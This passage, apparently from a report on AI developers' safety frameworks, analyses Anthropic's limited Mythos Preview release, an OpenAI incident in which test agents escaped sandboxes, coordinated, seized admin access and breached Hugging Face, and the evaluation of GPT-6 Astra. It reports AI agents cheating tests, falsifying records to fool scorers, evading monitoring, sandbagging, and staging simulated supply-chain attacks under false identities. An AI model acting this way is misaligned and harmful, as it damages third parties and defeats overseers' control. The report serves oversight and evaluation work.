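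Anthropic also tested whether models could exploit known bugs in the Firefox browser, giving each model 50 groups of crashes to start from. Mythos Preview nearly always built its attack on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than before. After reading a few of the records, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had recognised the two bugs as the most promising, then spent its effort failing to exploit them instead of working on bugs it could use. The original test had therefore missed some of Sonnet's ability, a small elicitation gap that the second version revealed.

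A test can also be too easy to show how able a model is. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative. METR warns that its own time-horizon estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. Analysts' small decisions also matter more when a model has solved nearly all of a test suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one mistake in the statistical model lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less.

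A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could then hide an ability or behave better than usual. METR saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR was mainly worried about behaviour, and said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### Three scores for one model

METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts.

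| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out cheating attempts removes data on several of the longest tasks, which are the ones that determine a high score. This left METR with so little data that the upper limit came to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

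METR's usual method has another drawback for judging hacking ability. It counts an attempt as a failure if the model exploits a flaw in its test environment, even though finding and exploiting flaws is a skill hackers need. The 11.3 hours may be a fair estimate of how well GPT-5.6 Sol does honest software work, but a rule about hacking should require such attempts to be recorded separately.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment is reasonable, but an outside evaluation should ideally not depend on the developer's own figures, and the spring's results had just shown that a single new model can depart from a trend.

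### Whether Anthropic's framework required it to hold back Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had very strong general abilities, so for the first time Anthropic reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, the same day version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. In further tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

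On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. It reasoned that the same skills help attackers and defenders, and that a limited release would let defenders fix flaws first. Anthropic monitored how these organisations used the model but did not block risky requests, because defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers.

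Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to set these limits "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the policy's text supports this. Version 3.1, which was in force at the time, lists four capability thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, opportunities for serious sabotage by an AI system, and automated research. None of them covers hacking. Anthropic applied its usual filters for known weapons to Mythos Preview, and judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

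The footnote covers only this one policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, which defines catastrophic risk to include a single incident that causes $1 billion in damage. A large cyberattack could do that. But Anthropic said it set the limits because of the model's hacking ability and the help this could give attackers, and did not cite a legal duty. Anthropic's managers probably made the decision on their own judgment, outside the company's main framework. Version 3.1, which took effect five days before the announcement, had clarified that they were free to do so.

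*Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes two opposing readings of the footnote. One is that the policy failed to control a dangerous release, and the other is that the danger was of a specific kind outside the policy's scope. The second reading is right about the text, but it is a weak defence because a framework is supposed to identify severe risks in advance, and this one omitted the risk that led Anthropic to withhold its most capable model. As far as hacking was concerned, less cautious managers could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking the policy. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, has a threshold for hacking.

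Someone who had read only version 3.1 would have had no reason to expect the limited release. Anthropic's less formal statements were a better guide to what it did next. In the April system card, it said it would block prohibited uses of future general-release models with strong hacking skills, and in many or most cases risky dual uses too. In June, it released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block hacking and biology tasks. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

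## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: harm before the deployment check

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype in a test. Most of the safeguards attached to the hacking threshold in OpenAI's framework applied only when the company released a model or used it widely internally.

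### What the framework required at each stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The table shows what the framework requires of a model that reaches either level for hacking. Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, while those against misalignment are meant to stop it from doing harm that nobody asked for.

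| Stage | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Training and small-scale testing** | Security controls | Safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard; OpenAI must halt further development until it has defined that standard |
| **Large-scale use inside OpenAI** | Security controls and safeguards against misalignment | Same |
| **Release to outside users** | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Same |

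A High model in training or in a small test therefore needed only security controls. The gap matters most for a research model that nobody plans to release, because it never reaches the release check and may never be widely used inside the company.

The framework's entry on hacking already warned that models could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and limit every other risk if they could work for long periods without direction and get around monitoring or sandboxes (isolated computers that limit what a model can reach). A model could do this the first time someone runs it with tools, long before any large-scale use. An appraiser who compared that warning with the required safeguards could have asked in April 2025 why the safeguards against misalignment began so late.

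She would also have struggled to judge the security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same month, called the High standard "super vague" and said nobody could work out a level of security from principles like these. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's July test environment met the company's own standard.

### The breach in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use tools and work by themselves. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, without its usual safeguards.

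OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Agents got around both restrictions through a shared internal service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

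Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

The agents were trying to cheat on their test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's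 version of the test did not include the check that the agents expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Some agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The table sets what the agents did against what OpenAI knew.

| Date | Agents' actions | OpenAI's response |
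|---|---|---|
| **26 May** | Reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team noticed at around this time |
| **26–27 June** | Took administrator control of the shared service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
| **4–7 July** | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests |
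| **8 July** | Reached the internet again | None |
| **11–13 July** | Broke into Hugging Face | None |
| **19–21 July** | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed it the next day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its part in the breach because the agents later attacked OpenAI too. They read 956 stored secrets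 there, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The earlier warnings are clearer in hindsight. In late May, one team saw one agent behaving oddly, and few people would have predicted from that what happened in July. It surprised even one of the independent investigators, who wrote the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI's response to the finding of 5 July is harder to excuse. Staff then had evidence that something running in the company's research environment had taken administrator control of a shared system, yet the company resumed its hacking tests two days later. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders of the response had not understood the significance of the message board that another team had seen in May.

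Wijk and colleagues independently checked what the agents did, but not why OpenAI's defences failed. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. Both sides agreed that the investigation would not assess how well the safeguards or OpenAI's response worked, so readers depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of what caused the failure. The investigators acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

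### Why the monitoring was off

OpenAI already had AI monitors that checked for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company concentrated these monitors on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use of its leading models and its main training runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the monitors did not run on the July tests. Ordinary security tools did run and raised several alerts, but they look for unusual network activity and can't show what a model is trying to do.

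Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, and said that for AI, "you should expect the unexpected" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. This is a good reason to remove filters, but not monitors, which can watch a model without stopping it from doing the task. A hacking test also needs monitoring more than most work does, because testers give the model tools, ask it to attack something and remove the usual restraints. After the incident, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

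### Measurement and scope

Pachocki describes a failure of measurement, which left a capability gap. Some of that gap was unavoidable, because OpenAI was running the test to find out how well the model could hack. A rule that adds safeguards only after a test has shown that a model is dangerous does not protect against harm during the test itself.

The framework was also too narrow in scope. Even if OpenAI had known exactly how capable the research model was and had classed it as High, the framework would have required only security controls for small-scale testing. OpenAI might have had to add safeguards against misalignment if tens of thousands of test agents counted as "large-scale internal deployment", but it says only a few staff used the model for research. OpenAI first publicly described it as a "pre-release model", but the later technical report says the company never intended to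 release it. If the report is right, the framework's release check would never have applied to the model.

Better measurement would have been enough only if it had rated the model Critical, the level at which safeguards must begin during development. OpenAI has not given it that rating, and calls the later GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. The model arguably qualified, because its agents used previously unknown flaws to attack a real company's well-defended systems. But hundreds of agents shared discoveries to do this, and Wijk and colleagues think that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. A test that scores each agent separately would therefore have understated what many copies of the model could do together.

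A developer needs better tests or a wider safety margin to fix a failure of measurement, but has to apply the safeguards earlier to fix a failure of scope. It can do that without knowing how capable the next model will be. Scope is also much easier to judge in advance. Someone reading a document from April 2025 could see the stage at which each safeguard began, but could not have learned from it what a 2026 model would be able to do.

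Neither failure explains the June decision to let the test continue or the July decision to resume testing. Staff had received alerts by then, and a broader rule or a more accurate test would have helped only if someone had acted on the result.

The Hugging Face breach came nowhere near the scale of damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm, so a defender of the framework can fairly say that it did not fail at its main purpose. But OpenAI's controls did little to limit the damage, which stayed limited because the agents were mainly looking for information about a test and because Hugging Face shut them out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that another breach like this could hit a bank or a hospital.

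Anthropic had this gap too. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reported its own breaches during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The two companies' frameworks were built quite differently, and an appraiser who only compared them with each other could easily have missed a weakness they shared.

### What OpenAI changed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports.

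The most important rule change is that OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. On 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it extended the requirement to every other use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

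This rule closes most of the gap in scope, since it applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. But it still depends on measuring capability correctly. If OpenAI wrongly judges a new model to be less capable than Sol, it may leave the model unmonitored, which is close to what Pachocki says went wrong in July. OpenAI could avoid this by monitoring every new model until tests show it is safely below the limit. This would apply the "cannot rule out" standard to the test as well as to the release.

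OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, on-call staff could let a test continue even after confirming that the agents were misbehaving, but the new rule makes stopping the default. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, still called the measures "by no means sufficient" because models are improving so quickly, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*.

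On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. It was still using the existing framework when it classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, and it does not appear to have published the new version by the end of October 2026. The separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026, before the incident, explains how the company's practices fit the laws of California and the European Union. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

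Until OpenAI publishes the new version, the stricter rules exist mainly in announcements and reports. Outsiders will find it harder to hold OpenAI to rules stated that way than to a framework with numbered versions and a list of changes.

In September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet, despite the stronger isolation OpenAI had been installing since July. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

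### Replaying the incident

In October OpenAI published a test in which it replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring system in place, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

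A replay like this is useful because the agents behaved in ways that no test designer had planned, which makes the recording more realistic than an invented scenario. The result shows that the new system can find the signs of trouble in the record, and that a warning could have arrived early enough for someone to act on it. If the system had missed the incident, OpenAI would have known at once that it was inadequate.

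The 30-hour figure needs some care, however. In the technical report's timeline, agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. The figures from the replay fit better with the night of 9 July, when an agent broke out of its own sandbox and then got online. If OpenAI measured from that point, the alert would have come almost two days after the first forbidden connection, though still early enough.

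One success is also weak evidence of how often the system works. A monitor that catches only half of all incidents has a 50% chance of catching any given one. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least nine in ten, OpenAI would need to see it catch 29 out of 29 separate incidents. The 700 agents in the attack don't count as 700 separate incidents, because they were copying one another.

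The replay is even weaker evidence if the monitor had already been tuned to the incident. While reviewing old training and test runs, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising that kind of behaviour. If the system used in the replay included those improvements, OpenAI tested it partly on the case it had learned from.

Suppose a general monitor catches 90% of all escapes, while a narrow one, tuned to the July incident, catches 95% of escapes like that one but only 30% of others. An appraiser initially thinks OpenAI's monitor is equally likely to be general or narrow. If it catches a replay of the July incident, her probability that it is general barely changes, falling from 50% to 49%, because both kinds would probably catch the replay. If it then catches an escape of a different kind, her probability rises to about 74%.

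A fix for a known problem may do little to protect against the next one, as OpenAI had already seen in July. It blocked the routes that agents had used to take control of its shared service and brought a rebuilt version online early on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, agents had found another way to the internet. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

A replay also leaves out the people who receive the alert. On 27 June an alert reached OpenAI's staff, who investigated it correctly and let the test continue. OpenAI could run unannounced drills to find out whether staff would now respond differently.

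A replay of one incident also doesn't measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would pass. If Larch ran 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, its staff would face ten false alarms a day. They might soon start dismissing alerts, including the real one.

Finally, agents in a future incident could react to the new monitor, which agents in a recording cannot do. In July many of the agents studied how to falsify the record of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. The agents paid little attention to hiding their reasoning, which helps a monitor that reads it, but a model that expected such a monitor might take more care to hide its reasoning.

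The September escape is better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew in advance what the monitor would have to detect. It flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. But this case also involved a model reaching the internet from a sandbox, so the monitor may be worse at detecting other kinds of misbehaviour. Successful detections are also more likely to become known than failures. Without Hugging Face's announcement and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the July breach might have stayed hidden for much longer.

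An adversarial test avoids some of these problems because people who did not build the monitor choose how to challenge it. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to test its safety systems for three weeks, and they found several weaknesses, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. Those findings are a better guide to the next incident than a successful replay of the last one, if OpenAI fixes the weaknesses and lets the testers try again with new methods.

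## GPT-6 Astra: deciding that a critical threshold has been reached

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and two days later it began to release the model. OpenAI had no model at that level when it published the current definition in April 2025, so its staff had to decide whether Astra fitted a description written without an example.

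### The wording of the threshold

OpenAI classes a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that a product's makers don't yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

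Several of these words require judgment. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or which defences make a system "hardened". The lower level, High, covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, so part of the boundary between the two levels depends on the word "reasonably". "Novel" is also hard to judge, since most new attacks combine known techniques. OpenAI's explanation of the danger also refers to exploits for "all software", which is a much stricter standard than "many" systems.

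Larch's threshold of six practice networks leaves no such doubt, because anyone with the test results can check whether a model has reached it. OpenAI could have done something similar by naming ten products and setting the threshold at five. But a list from 2025 could soon be out of date, and a company might test its models only on the products listed. The looser wording let OpenAI use tests that did not exist when it wrote the framework. It also let the company decide a borderline case either way.

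OpenAI acknowledges that the decision involves "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as having High hacking ability in February 2026. In early August, a few days of tests on the unreleased Astra showed large advances, and on the evening of the 6th the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding was preliminary (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*), and OpenAI had not yet classed the model as Critical.

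That distinction mattered because the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights. The framework gives some support for this partial pause, because it calls for additional safeguards during development, and does not mention a halt, for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

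The uncertainty lasted 25 days. Four days before it ended, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, saying that its new safety and security requirements were in place. Nothing suggests that OpenAI delayed the designation to avoid the halt, but a less careful company could do so by keeping a model under assessment for months while continuing to train it. A framework could prevent this by applying the halt from the day the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

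OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it designated Astra Critical, it had not yet published the revision it announced in August, so outsiders had no written Critical standard to compare with the safeguards it chose.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

One of OpenAI's automated tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The company thinks the score may be inflated because the model could have learned about older flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory.

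OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. It also found and used two zero-days during the test. Finding them is more relevant to the threshold than the score is, because a test that gives the model a known flaw can't show whether it would find an unknown one.

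The most direct evidence came from trials supervised by OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, then watched for safety problems without offering ideas. Astra could use up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it broke through the defences of a widely used browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

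Tests by Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These findings are compatible if Irregular reserves "fully hardened" for stronger defences than those of an up-to-date browser, or if it gave the model less time. Even so, the designation depends heavily on the meaning of "hardened". Astra qualifies under OpenAI's reading, but under a stricter one Irregular's result is evidence against the designation. The meaning of "many" matters too, because OpenAI explained the designation by paraphrasing the first condition, saying that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across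 many well-protected systems". One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many", although Irregular's zero-days extend the range.

The designation was probably right. The evidence that Astra could work without human help is strong, and the remaining doubt is mostly about how many systems it could break into. OpenAI took the cautious view, though doing so was somewhat against its own interests. However, a company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's result and kept the model at High without clearly breaking the framework. A score fixed in advance would have made this harder. OpenAI had set provisional scores to indicate Critical ability in biology, all of which Astra fell short of, but it reports no equivalent scores for the hacking tests.

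### The case for release

OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, another phrase with no numerical threshold. OpenAI considered the risk that people would misuse Astra and the risk that Astra would attack something by itself.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the AI models that wrote the requests were told to defeat earlier GPT models. But half the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra.

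Astra still complied with 8.5% of the requests. If attempts were independent, a criminal who made five would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 93% against Sol. In practice, he would also have to get past separate filters. Four private organisations attacked the model together with its safeguards, and none found a trick that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under its normal settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

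OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach to see whether Astra would attack something by itself. It chose the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking in July, and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into that infrastructure in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. OpenAI had not trained Astra on imitations of this test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

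Monitoring was the weakest part of the case. OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitors to most outside use of Astra, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers told the models to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol nearly every time. When researchers told Astra to attack the planted targets, monitors that could also see its actions caught every attack. Doing badly on purpose leaves no such evidence in a model's actions, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this reliably.

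If a model hides its ability, that does little to undermine a finding that it is dangerous. The concern is OpenAI's decision that Astra had not reached the Critical threshold for biology or the High threshold for AI that improves itself. Astra hid its ability in these tests because researchers told it to, which is not evidence that it did so elsewhere. But if a developer can't detect deliberate failure, its future findings that a model is below a threshold will deserve less trust.

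### The opposite result from AISI

AISI tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people will use. It gave the model simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. In some runs, Astra invented false identities and made useful contributions to an open-source project so that the project's developers would trust it and accept its malicious code.

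OpenAI published an early version of this result in its September system card, when it released Astra. The model had behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The card gave no figure for Astra's predecessor, Sol, so readers could see that Astra had a problem but not that it did worse than Sol. On 28 September AISI reported that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, had completed simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's rate is so much higher than in the first report that AISI probably changed the test or the settings.

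The other comparisons favour Astra. They include one by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked planted targets during hacking tasks | OpenAI | 56% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
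| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack outside the task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first and last rows look contradictory, since in both a model is stuck on a hacking task and could attack something it shouldn't. Missing safeguards don't explain the difference, because both testers had turned off the models' hacking safeguards. At least three other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

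One possible explanation is that Astra is more skilled rather than more willing. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Suppose Sol tried in 60% of runs and succeeded in about a tenth of those attempts, while Astra tried in 32% and succeeded in nine tenths. Sol would then complete attacks in about 6% of runs and Astra in about 29%, even though Astra tried about half as often. AISI's figures don't show whether this happened. If it did, Astra would really be better behaved than Sol, but it would still complete more attacks because it is more skilled.

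The models may also respond differently to different temptations. OpenAI's test offered a shortcut through the test's own systems, which resembles the cheating that its training penalises. AISI's test offered a long route through other people's software. Astra may have learned to avoid the first without learning a general rule about staying within its task. Its behaviour did depend on wording. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the rate in the early version of the test fell from 12% to 0.4% (2 of 500 runs).

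Astra often suspected that AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes pointed to real mistakes in it. AISI's result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt. But AISI notes that other developers' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them. Suspicion also weakens the reassuring results, since a model may behave well because it thinks it is being watched. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because of this, and because it had only three days, Apollo did not regard the low rates it found as substantial evidence either way.

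Agents also go beyond their permitted scope outside simulations, and real cases provide a rough check on the simulated rate. After a security incident, UK AISI reviewed 122 of its own test runs and found that agents had gone out of scope in ten. Sol was involved in 35 runs and went out of scope in one, or 2.9%. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 15%, which is compatible with the 6.3% in the simulation, though the two figures don't count exactly the same behaviour.

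Which model is safer therefore depends on the situations it will face. Suppose every tempting situation resembled one of these two tests, and an attempt on a planted target were as bad as a completed supply-chain attack. Astra would then do more harm than Sol only if more than 71% of the situations resembled AISI's. If the two kinds of situation were equally common instead, Astra would do more harm only if a supply-chain attack were at least 2.4 times as serious as an attempt on a planted target. It could easily be that serious, because it can reach thousands of people unconnected to the test. Nobody knows how common each kind of situation is or how much more serious one kind of misbehavior is than the other, so neither result settles which model is safer.

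A single pre-release test can show that a model sometimes does something dangerous, but a score of zero applies only to situations like the one tested. OpenAI added a similar warning to its system card six days after the release. Repeating the same test would not have revealed what AISI found, because extra runs make the estimate more precise without changing the situation being tested. OpenAI could learn more by asking several outside groups to design different tests, and by reporting its previous model's result beside each new one.

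### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI's figures appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release, planned for October, of a successor called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The framework deserves some of the credit. It requires OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards are sufficient before releasing a High or Critical model, and it lists harm that a model causes without being asked as one of the dangers. The evidence it suggests includes the model following its instructions consistently, even when they are vague. If the safeguards are not sufficient, OpenAI must not release the model. OpenAI's managers therefore had to answer the question, whereas Anthropic's managers had to raise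 it themselves when they held back Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's policy had contained no hacking threshold.

The framework still left the decision to OpenAI, because it sets no rate of unauthorised actions above which OpenAI must withhold a model, and it describes its examples of evidence as illustrations. OpenAI released Astra after AISI had seen it attack outside targets in 12% of runs, then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a fault that sounds similar. The second model may have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter after another of its models escaped onto the internet in September. Both decisions are consistent with the framework, so someone who had read only that document could have predicted that OpenAI would examine the problem, but not that it would cancel the release.

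Two facts from internal records would show how much the framework contributed: whether the Safety Advisory Group had set a limit on unauthorised actions before it saw the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and how the original Astra scored on the same tests. If the original Astra would also have failed, then OpenAI's standard changed within a month while the published rule stayed the same.

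## The EU AI Act: a law drafted before general-purpose models became widespread

Legislators usually need years to change a law, while a company can start applying its safety framework more strictly within weeks, so a law depends much more on what its drafters expected than a safety framework does. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and wrote it around particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Rules were added later for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products.

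### What the Commission assessed in 2021

The European Commission publishes impact assessments with its major proposals to compare the options and estimate their costs and benefits. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act compared five options.

| Option | Coverage | Compliance costs by 2025 | Cost of checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Voluntary label** | Any system whose maker applied for the label | Up to €3 billion, all voluntary | None |
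| **2. Separate laws** | Specific uses, one law at a time | No estimate | No estimate |
| **3. One law for high-risk AI** | High-risk uses | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
| **3+. The same law plus codes of conduct** | High-risk uses, with voluntary codes for the rest | €100–500 million, or up to €3 billion with the voluntary part | Slightly over €100 million |
| **4. One law for all AI** | Every system, whatever its risk | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

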